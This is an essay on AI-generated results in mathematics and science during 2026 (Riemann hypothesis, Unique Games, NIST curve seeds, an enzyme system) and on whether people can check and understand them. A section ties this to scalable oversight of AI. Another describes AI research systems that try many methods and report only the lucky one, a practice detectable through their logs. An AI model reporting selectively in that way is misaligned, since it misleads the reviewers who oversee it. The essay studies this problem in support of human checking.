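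Claude then took the lead. The full problem required theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical kind of function into another. Each lift could imitate one unit of multiplicity, so the question was how many to chain together. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, or a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians, and says there were tens of similar moments. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote in the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. He admits he knows little about this branch of mathematics and could only paraphrase Claude's summary of the parts where Claude was the expert.

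### Checking and shortening the proof

Alpöge published only a Lean version because the ordinary written version had passed 250,000 pages. The Lean version has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is more Lean code than people have ever written.

Volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they established. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people ran the new code through Lean without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement rather than a weaker version. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the steps, and two of these checkers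 come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check he ran at the University of Waterloo with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He found that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second checker accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results they depend on.

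On 25 November Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein finished checking this version the next day, and all six checkers he used accepted it. Sernau's group also made a second edition for people who want to read the proof, which is longer, at 300,000 lines, but evidently easier to follow.

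Mathematicians are still far from understanding either version. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 numbered statements but doesn't yet fully prove any of them. Alpöge intends to write a proper account himself and expects others to find much shorter arguments.

### Did Claude need Alpöge?

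Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is a long-standing critic of the AI industry, but he has some evidence for this claim. Claude failed in August, when it had only a challenge from a member of staff, and succeeded in November, when Alpöge guided it. No person had managed a proof in more than 160 years. If it is fair to compare the pair's success with both of these failures, Alpöge and Claude did something together that neither could do alone, which makes this the most impressive case of synergy in any of the five fields.

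The comparison is loose, though, because the available models may have improved between August and November, and by then OpenAI had published the argument in which Alpöge recognised Stepanov's method. Claude might have succeeded in November without Alpöge. Alessandro Maria Masullo's 940-page draft of a rival proof, written without AI assistance, may also show that people didn't need AI, but he says it has problems and is far from ready.

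Events three days later suggest that an individual's guidance can be replaceable. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks the two proofs use similar techniques. If two separate teams reached similar proofs at almost the same time, neither team's people can have supplied an idea that nobody else would have found.

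An experiment could measure what Alpöge's judgement added to the Riemann proof, which his own recollections can't do, however honest they are. Researchers would take a model that has never seen the proof, give it everything published by 6 October, and run it many times with the same computing budget, including Alpöge's suggestions in only half the runs. Anthropic presumably still has such a model, but the experiment would be expensive.

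Alpöge's role resembles Edwards's in correspondence chess. Alpöge suggested an approach because he knew Stepanov's method well, and Claude and Lean turned that idea into a proof. A bad suggestion would have wasted only computing time, as with Edwards's bishop move against Lobanov.

### An "alien" proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

OpenAI's release on 6 October contained hundreds of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. A unique game is a puzzle with many variables, each taking one of k values. Every rule links two variables and matches each value of the first with exactly one value of the second. If some solution satisfies every rule, it is easy to find, because choosing a value for one variable fixes the values of all the variables connected to it, leaving only k cases to try.

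The conjecture concerns puzzles whose best solutions break a few rules. Under the conjecture, for any small number ε and a large enough k, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some solution satisfies at least 1 − ε of the rules from puzzles where no solution satisfies more than ε of them. With ε = 0.01, these thresholds are 99% and 1%. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for a vast class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The conjecture also implies that for many practical optimisation problems, finding answers even slightly better than today's standard approximations is NP-hard.

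Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) includes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. Proofs in this area usually depend on a code, a way of writing a variable's value as a long string of bits so that checking just a few of them will usually reveal a mistake. The AI proof uses what Moshkovitz called "a completely new bizarre code", which is constructed recursively. She described it as "some alien craziness" and would have expected the long code or the short code instead.

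She also suspected that a proof exists that uses a more natural code. This expert hunch may prove valuable as a guide to something simpler, but if the AI had followed it from the start, it might not have found a proof yet. Experts' taste for natural constructions could be a hindrance in mathematics, as biochemists' habits were in Foldit. Nobody has compared searches with and without such guidance.

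Understanding the paper was itself work. Moshkovitz found it so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra for the basic properties of one component, it assembled them from claims scattered through the paper. Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently no human had yet understood more than a few of the released proofs, if any.

Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who heard rumours of the AI proof and rushed to publish a milestone result of their own first. Although Moshkovitz had just lost her main research problem, she could imagine a mathematical world that is "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas" for AI to check and carry out.

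### Authors who verified, simplified and clarified

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song described a smaller role for themselves. On 23 November they posted a new method for finding minimum spanning trees. If a company wants to connect a group of towns by cable and knows the price of every possible link, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. The new method runs in linear time, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the network.

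The best earlier method without random choices missed this target by a factor of α(n), which grows so slowly that it never exceeds about four for any network that could exist. The improvement therefore matters more to theory than to practice. Computer scientists had wanted it for decades, and Moshkovitz had spent about two years on this problem as well.

The three authors used OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. In a statement that Aaronson quotes, they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Presumably they also chose the problem, although that was an easy choice for specialists. Unlike Alpöge, they don't mention suggesting an approach.

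Their paper is probably a better guide to ordinary research in the near future than the Riemann proof is. Most researchers don't have a plan dating from their student days, but many have access to a public model and a list of open problems. Tao says AI users increasingly need no special expertise to get solutions to problems that mathematicians previously thought difficult.

### Which jobs has AI begun to do?

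**Choosing the question** is still mostly a human job. People posed all the famous problems above, spent decades making them famous, and knew why they cared about them. Tao said in a March interview that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect its proof to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields, as Williams reports. Claude took a small step towards choosing a question in August, when it had an impossible assignment and ended up improving a related bound. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Axios, for *AI is changing math* (2026), that this showed AI is "capable of doing interesting mathematical research", beyond solving the specific problems people give it. But a person had still set the general direction, and the bound was already a recognised goal.

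AI now suggests many of the approaches to proofs, and seems to do this best when the approach is technical. It found the strange code for unique games, the main ideas for spanning trees and the length of Claude's chain of theta lifts. The one clear case here of a person contributing an approach in late 2026 is Alpöge's broader analogy between two areas, and Alpöge is a mathematician of rare breadth who works at the company that makes Claude.

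Judging significance has become harder because there is more to judge. Aaronson gives the number of results OpenAI released on 6 October as 372, while Williams gives 706. Someone has to decide which are worth months of study, and Aaronson did this for his own field by listing about a dozen he meant to follow. Alpöge used the same skill to predict what AI would do next. He says that when he saw how accurately one OpenAI proof handled a difficult equation, he knew the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, would be solved. He reported this prediction only after OpenAI had announced a solution in September, so it is hard to know how many such hunches were wrong. AI systems could also rank results, but without a record of which rankings turned out well, neither their judgement nor a mathematician's has had the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require.

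AI has clearly begun to simplify proofs. Claude helped to cut the Riemann proof to less than a two-hundredth of its length in five days. Shortening a proof is easy to automate because a checker can confirm that the shorter version is still valid. Finding the simplest idea behind a proof is harder to score, as the two editions of Sernau's version suggest. Counting lines instead of measuring clarity would be a loose scoring function of the kind AlphaEvolve exploited.

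AI already helps explain proofs too, as it did for Moshkovitz and Rubinstein. In both cases, a specialist asked the questions and judged the answers. Unlike the other jobs, explanation needs people even if AI writes every word, because a reader finds out whether an explanation works by trying to use the idea.

### Is understanding the purpose of mathematics?

Many mathematicians think that AI proofs leave the most important job undone, which is helping people understand mathematics. The classic argument is *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) by the Fields medallist William Thurston. Thurston preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and thought that asking how they prove theorems was misleading. His example was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbours match. Kenneth Appel and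 Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked a huge number of cases. In Thurston's view, people objected to the proof mainly because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and few seriously doubted that it was.

Thurston also drew on his early career, when he quickly proved a series of powerful theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, and some warned students away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He believed many good questions remained. But his papers were hard for outsiders to learn from, and he had assumed people wanted answers. "More than the knowledge, people want personal understanding," he concluded. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he worked much harder to teach others how he thought, and that field flourished. AI companies that publish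 hundreds of proofs in a day are repeating his experience with foliations on a far larger scale.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, apply Thurston's argument to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which conveys ideas that people can grasp, share and use. Before AI, the two went together because nobody could produce an enormous logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, in which case De Toffoli and Duede say it has supplied an answer but not yet a solution.

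Mathematicians don't think intelligibility is enough either. In the early 1990s Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained about one of Thurston's own theorems, for which he had offered a great insight but incomplete proofs. They said it had become "a roadblock rather than an inspiration" because others could neither rely on the result nor get credit for filling in the details.

Aaronson agrees with much of this, though he has no patience with people who belittle AI's results. He expects that mathematicians won't be satisfied with the Riemann proof until they can "explain and distill and reconstruct the ideas for themselves", and he thinks this will probably take years. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, has a related worry that mathematicians will lose direct experience of understanding.

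However, an answer that nobody understands can still be very useful. Hundreds of papers and books had derived results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and all of those results became theorems in November, before anyone had understood the proof. A programmer can likewise use a faster algorithm without knowing why it works. De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians want more than an answer, but their definition of "solution" understates how useful such an answer is.

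Thurston's argument also justifies a smaller role for people than it seems to. If the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, people will always have a place in it, but as learners. They contribute to the next discovery only if what they have understood helps to find it. Alpöge's knowledge of Stepanov's method apparently did help, which is the best recent evidence for the practical value of understanding. That value could shrink if future models can build directly on one another's formal proofs, even if people still want to understand mathematics as much as they do now.

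Mathematicians disagree about how to respond. Tao describes problem solving as a proxy for more valuable long-term goals. The proxy worked while proofs were scarce, because anyone who solved a hard problem had usually learned something important. Now that proofs are abundant, he thinks that blindly pursuing solutions alone is harmful. The number of solved problems was like the scoring function in Foldit, and AI can now raise that number without supplying everything it stood for.

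In its harsher *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics denies that the release advances mathematics at all and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Jeremy Avigad, a logician who works on formal proof, finds his colleagues generally positive in *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), although they all expect their daily work to change. The Academy for the Mathematical Sciences in Britain expects people to remain essential for finding promising questions, providing key ideas, assessing reliability, developing understanding and putting discoveries to use, according to a passage that Tao quotes in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (2026). The academy published this list in October. Within a month, Khanna, Putterman and Song had credited AI with all the main ideas in their paper, so at least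 the item about key ideas already looks doubtful.

There may also be problems that AI can't solve. Tao points out that most problems at the current frontier remain open even after massive spending on computing, and that there will always be harder ones. The best-known candidate is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, and thinks an AI proof could come at any time. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, also believes P ≠ NP but sees no good way to prove it. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), he repeats an old prediction that he won't see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Even if Fortnow is right, people would have no obvious advantage over AI on this problem, since he expects both to fail.

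## Can people check a scientific result they could not have found?

Volunteers needed only a day to confirm the Riemann proof, which no person had managed to find. If the rest of science worked this way, people could supervise research they could no longer do themselves. Many proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on this hope. For example, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) assumes that, for many tasks, people can evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce it.

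In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1, a 21-digit number, equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly spent his Sundays for three years finding those factors, but anyone can check them by multiplying them in a few minutes.

Other answers are harder to check. If a program proposes a delivery route through 50 towns, a clerk can quickly add up its length, but nobody knows a quick general way to confirm that no other route is shorter. Checking is easy when the answer includes the evidence needed to confirm it, as Cole's factors did, and scientific results vary greatly in how much of that evidence they include.

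### What a proof checker guarantees

A formal proof contains all the evidence needed to check it. In the proof assistant Lean, someone writes a theorem in a formal language, and a person or an AI system supplies a proof in the same language. A small core program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier step by one of a few rules of inference, such as the rule that if A is true and A implies B, then B is true. The kernel rejects the proof if any step fails this check.

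A proof assistant's kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it or why, so people don't have to trust the AI that found it. If the kernel works correctly and accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to check whether the formal statement means what they intended and which axioms the proof used.

The axioms are the easier part to check. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones, but a proof can add others. Someone could add the theorem itself as an axiom, and the kernel would accept the resulting one-line "proof". Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so a person can detect this trick in seconds.

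Checking the statement takes more knowledge. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The familiar rule (a − b) + b = a fails when a is 2 and b is 3, because the left side is 3. Someone who forgets this convention may write a formal problem that differs from the one on paper. A statement can also be true because it covers no cases. "Every even prime greater than two is a perfect square" is a valid theorem, since there are no such primes.

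### A correct proof of an easier problem

In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave a formal version of a problem by Paul Erdős to Aristotle, Harmonic's proof-finding program. The problem had been open for almost 30 years. Aristotle found a proof in about six hours, and the proof checker Lean confirmed it in about a minute.

The problem starts with several whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For example, 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. All the powers of each number go into one list. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of entries from that list, using each entry at most once.

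It matters a great deal whether 1, which is d to the power zero, counts as a power. If it does, the list for 3, 4 and 7 begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, and a short argument settles the question. For any entry x, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these totals for every d gives at least x − 1. So each entry is at most one more than the sum of the smaller entries, and a list with this property is known to produce every whole number as a sum of its entries.

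Without the 1s, the list can't produce 5, 6 or 8, and proving that such gaps eventually stop is much harder. Erdős had studied this harder version in a 1996 paper with three colleagues, but he used looser wording elsewhere, and the formal statement followed the looser wording. Aristotle's proof was correct but left the harder problem open. Lean couldn't have detected the difference. Mathematicians noticed it when they compared the formal statement with the earlier literature.

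Mismatches of this kind are common. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh examined a standard set of competition problems used to test proof-finding programs. The formal and ordinary-language versions differed in more than half of the problems.

This risk was smaller for the Riemann hypothesis because its formal statement is short and well vetted. People would have much more to read if an AI system invented a new theory with hundreds of its own definitions. Lean could confirm every theorem in it, but could not check whether the definitions described anything worth studying.

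### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

Some results outside mathematics also allow an exact check. In October 2026 Claude solved an old puzzle about elliptic-curve cryptography, which browsers use to verify websites. The US standards agency NIST published a set of curves for this purpose in 2000. As Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains, those under suspicion have the form

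y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

where p is a large prime and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. The number b comes from a published seed, which a scrambling function called SHA-1 converts into the number that fixes b. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining them. Because of the scrambling, nobody could easily work backwards from a chosen b to a seed, but the agency could have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a secret weakness. Cook notes that the suspicion had some basis, since the NSA did put a backdoor in a different standard.

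Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who provided the seeds, remembered making them from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). He had forgotten the exact words, and in 2023, after his death, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for them.

*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke. Claude solved it in less than 30 minutes. Leaving out the joke may have helped, because the joke had misled human searchers, but nobody has reported a comparison run in which Claude was told about it.

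The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, drand48, started with the time on the computer's clock. The program took 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed and rejected those that gave an unsuitable curve. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes rewriting this procedure in another programming language and obtaining the published seeds. For the P-256 curve, the clock time was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the seed was the 1,842nd candidate.

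A coincidence is practically impossible. The longest run that Valsorda lists reached its 7,026th candidate, and testing that many for each of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998 would take about 4 × 10^11 tests. A seed can take 2^160 values, or about 10^48, so the chance of hitting a given seed by luck is less than one in 10^36, and the procedure reproduces several seeds. Valsorda could therefore be sure of the answer without trusting Claude or knowing how it had searched.

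The match proves where the seeds came from, but not that the curves are safe. Cook writes that Anthropic's researchers showed the curves "were not seeded with a backdoor". That conclusion needs another argument, partly because the procedure yields about twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda couldn't find out why the others are missing. He instead made a generous estimate of how much choice the NSA could have had. Even if it could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it had only about 2^30 (a billion) options, far fewer than the roughly 2^70 assumed by the best-known proposal for hiding a weakness in the seeds.

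A billion options might be enough to find a weak curve if one curve in a billion were weak, but they are far too few if weak curves are much rarer than that. The case for safety therefore also depends on Valsorda's judgement, taken from the cryptographers Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, that researchers would very likely have found the more common kind of weakness in 25 years of study.

### An enzyme system with no known function

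Three weeks before the seeds announcement, Anthropic reported a result that no computer could check. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a pattern in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR, the basis of today's best-known gene-editing tools, also first attracted attention as an unusual pattern of repeats.

Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and covered a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). Claude's agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and sent 19 reports to people for review.

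In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe an agent that was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see repeats "by eye". It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The system it found, called ART, consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 repeats. The researchers traced the agent's observation, which was much like an expert's intuition, to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

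Finding the pattern took less than a day, but nobody, including Anthropic's own experts, knows what ART does (Bassi, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*). The virus copies the array into separate short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, according to Constantin. That suggests the array has a use, but the researchers hadn't shown that the enzyme was active or that it worked on those RNAs.

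To learn more, biologists would have to purify the enzyme and test whether it copies RNA, disable it in a living virus, and remove the repeats to see what changes. Such work can take a long time. Japanese researchers first described CRISPR repeats in 1987, and an experiment showed that they help bacteria resist viruses only 20 years later. Anthropic's scientists posted their paper on the preprint server bioRxiv on 11 October, and no test since then seems to have settled ART's function. When Anthropic updated its announcement on 28 October, it still called the function unknown.

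Biologists have objected to calling the pattern a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post by one biologist, who said that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. If so, checking a result is easier than finding it only when the result is a complete answer. ART is closer to a good question, and people still have to do most of the work of answering it.

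Even the claim that Claude saw the pattern first is hard to check. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says his unpublished doctoral work describes the same finding, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He had kept drafts on a private Claude account and wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from them. Anthropic denies this, and Mestre says he can't demonstrate it. Because his work was unpublished, neither Claude nor a human reviewer could have ruled out his claim by reading more papers.

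### When experiments mislead

An experiment measures a proxy for what scientists want to know, and the proxy may mislead them. The Eterna players' best design for one RNA shape passed its chemical test but then failed during purification. Published experiments can also be hard to repeat. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology spent eight years trying to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers and completed only 50 experiments, from 23 papers. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that the typical effect was 85% smaller in the repeated experiments than in the originals.

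AI could make this problem worse by suggesting ideas faster than laboratories can test them. Claude's search produced 19 reports from less than one day of computation. If a small team needed six months to check each report, checking all of them would take more than nine years of work.

Testing many weak ideas would also make positive results less reliable. Suppose a test detects 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, the test gives 80 correct confirmations and 45 false ones, so 36% of the confirmations are wrong. If only ten are true, the same test gives eight correct confirmations and about 50 false ones, so 86% are wrong. AI would make positive results more reliable if it filtered out bad ideas before anyone tested them, as RNet did for RNA designs. A laboratory therefore needs to know how often its AI's earlier suggestions were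 right.

### Results without an agreed check

Some questions have no decisive experiment. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The teams made different but defensible choices about which other factors to allow for. An AI system could run all 29 analyses in minutes, but someone would still have to decide which answered the question, and a causal explanation of the pattern would need further assumptions.

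Experts also disagree about which work matters. In 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent 882 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. The organisers estimated that about half the list of accepted papers would have changed if the review process had been repeated.

Research ideas can look better before anyone tries them. In an earlier study, specialists in language technology rated an AI model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from one source or the other, and each spent more than 100 hours carrying it out. When reviewers saw the finished projects, scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones, and the AI's lead disappeared. The models are now old, and newer ones may have better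 ideas, but the result still warns that reviewers' first impressions can favour ideas that work out less well.

Reviewers miss many errors in ordinary papers too. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors in the first paper, and training barely helped. This is a better baseline for human review of AI-written research than the near-perfect review people often imagine.

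There is less direct evidence on how well people review AI-written papers. For *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) submitted three papers produced entirely by an AI system to a conference workshop. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI but not which ones. One of the three received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, but the team withdrew it as planned. In its own inspection, the team found mistakes, including a wrong citation for a well-known type of neural network, and concluded that none of the papers was good enough for the main conference. Three papers are too few to estimate an error rate, and workshops have lower standards, but the case shows that an AI-written paper with visible faults can pass review.

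Other faults can't be seen in a finished paper. Suppose an AI system tries 20 worthless methods, each with a 5% chance of looking successful by luck. The chance that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, and a paper that reports only that one will seem sound. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two AI research systems for this kind of selection and for other errors. An automated reviewer detected the problems much better when it had the systems' logs and code than when it had only the paper. AI-run research has an advantage here, because a machine can record every failed attempt, which human scientists rarely do. People would need to insist on seeing those records, and would probably need AI help to read them.

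### Knowing that a result is true and understanding it

A person can know that a result is true without understanding it. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle-physics experiment. It would transform science, they write, but scientists would still want to know how it made its predictions.

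According to the philosopher Henk de Regt, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it whose typical consequences they can recognise without doing the exact calculation. Someone who understands gases, for example, knows at once that heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside it. By this definition, understanding is close to intuition, and it gives people a way to notice when a later result looks wrong.

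Krenn and colleagues also say that, to understand something, an AI system would have to recognise such consequences, use them in a new setting and be able to teach a human expert. In their proposed test, a student learns a theory from either a person or a machine, and a referee questions the student. The machine passes if the referee can't tell which one taught the student. In 2022 they knew of no system that could do this.

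The definition distinguishes well between the year's results. Anyone who knows how the NSA made its seeds can generate the next acceptable candidate, but nobody can say why half of them went unpublished, so people only partly understand the result. With ART, biologists recognise the pattern but can't predict what would happen to a virus that lost its repeats.

When psychologists ask people how well they understand a zip or a flush toilet, most give a confident rating, then lower it after trying to explain how it works. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that AI will encourage scientists to overestimate their understanding in the same way. They also warn that researchers may think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools, and may treat AI as objective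 when it reflects the views in its training data. Messeri and Crockett fear that these illusions will produce a science in which "we produce more but understand less".

One answer is that scientists have always depended on results they can't check. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work. Trusting a machine may be no worse than trusting 98 colleagues. But those colleagues had different training and could catch one another's mistakes, whereas scientists everywhere may consult the same few AI models. Messeri and Crockett worry especially about this loss of variety.

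Eamon Duede argued in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that scientists don't need to understand how a network works if they use it only to suggest ideas and then justify those ideas by other means. The knot theorists did this when they proved the relation their network had suggested. Duede's argument also covers the seeds and formal proofs, because their justification doesn't depend on the AI that found the answer. It is less reassuring when the AI also analyses the data, writes the paper and explains it to the reviewer.

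Messeri and Crockett's warning is more an argument about risk than a measured effect, and AI explanations may also improve understanding, as they seem to have done for Moshkovitz. To test this, scientists could study a result with or without an AI explanation, rate their confidence, and then predict the outcome of a new case without AI. Comparing their confidence with their accuracy would show whether the explanation had taught them something or only made them feel that it had.

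| Kind of result | Human part in the check | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check, such as a formal proof or the curve seeds | Compare the statement with the intended problem, inspect definitions and axioms, rerun the program, decide what follows | The statement describes an easier problem, a proof uses an extra axiom, or people conclude more than the check confirmed |
| Experiment, such as tests of ART or an RNA design | Choose a test that could prove the idea wrong, carry it out, interpret the measurement | The measurement misses the real question, weak ideas produce many false positives, or laboratories can't keep up |
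| No agreed check, such as importance or a causal story from messy data | Compare independent analyses, inspect code and records, argue about assumptions and value | Reviewers miss errors, experts disagree, or a fluent explanation creates false confidence |

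## Do people keep the skill to check work they no longer do?

Even an exact check needs someone who knows the subject, as Aristotle's proof of the wrong Erdős problem showed. Today's mathematicians learned to spot such mismatches by doing mathematics themselves, mostly before AI could do it for them. Evidence is mixed on whether experts lose such skills once a machine takes over. There is stronger evidence that learners acquire less skill when AI gives them the answers, and this matters more for science because they will have to replace the people who check the work now.

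### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument about this problem is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which concerns industrial plants and aircraft that mostly run themselves. It goes as follows:

1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate. They leave the rest to a human operator, who must watch the system and take over when something goes wrong.
2. An operator who has to take over is probably facing an unusual fault, and therefore needs more skill than usual.
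3. Skill depends on use. Physical skills fade without practice, people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they develop a working knowledge of a plant only by running it and seeing the results.
4. Automation takes away most of that practice.

Operators are therefore least prepared when they are most needed. Watching the machine doesn't solve the problem, because even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Managers sometimes make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

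Bainbridge adds that a company usually installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. The operator then can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She also noticed that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

Parts of this argument are weaker for science than for a chemical plant. Lean checks proofs automatically, so nobody has to stay alert through 17 million lines of proof, and a scientist who doubts a result usually has weeks to look into it. But scientists are like plant operators in that their knowledge comes from using it, so the third and fourth steps still apply.

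### Accepting the machine's mistakes

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, can make people follow a wrong suggestion or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. This can happen to someone whose skills are intact, such as a doctor who would have seen the error if she had looked.

An experiment on automation bias needs a comparison group that gets no advice. Otherwise, errors on cases that are hard for both people and machines would look like evidence of bias. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a study by Jussupow and colleagues of medical diagnosis that included such a group. Doctors who received incorrect AI advice made more wrong diagnoses than doctors who received none. The advice misled experienced radiologists as well as novices, often because they monitored their own reasoning or the system poorly.

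A better machine may make the problem worse. In another experiment that Yao describes, recruiters with a high-quality AI tool lost interest in the task, deferred to the tool and stopped improving. Deferring is rational up to a point, since most overrides of a very accurate machine are mistakes, but people who stop checking its work can't catch its rare errors.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting these growths in late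 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the tool was used.

The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

| Examinations | Number | Found an adenoma |
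|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

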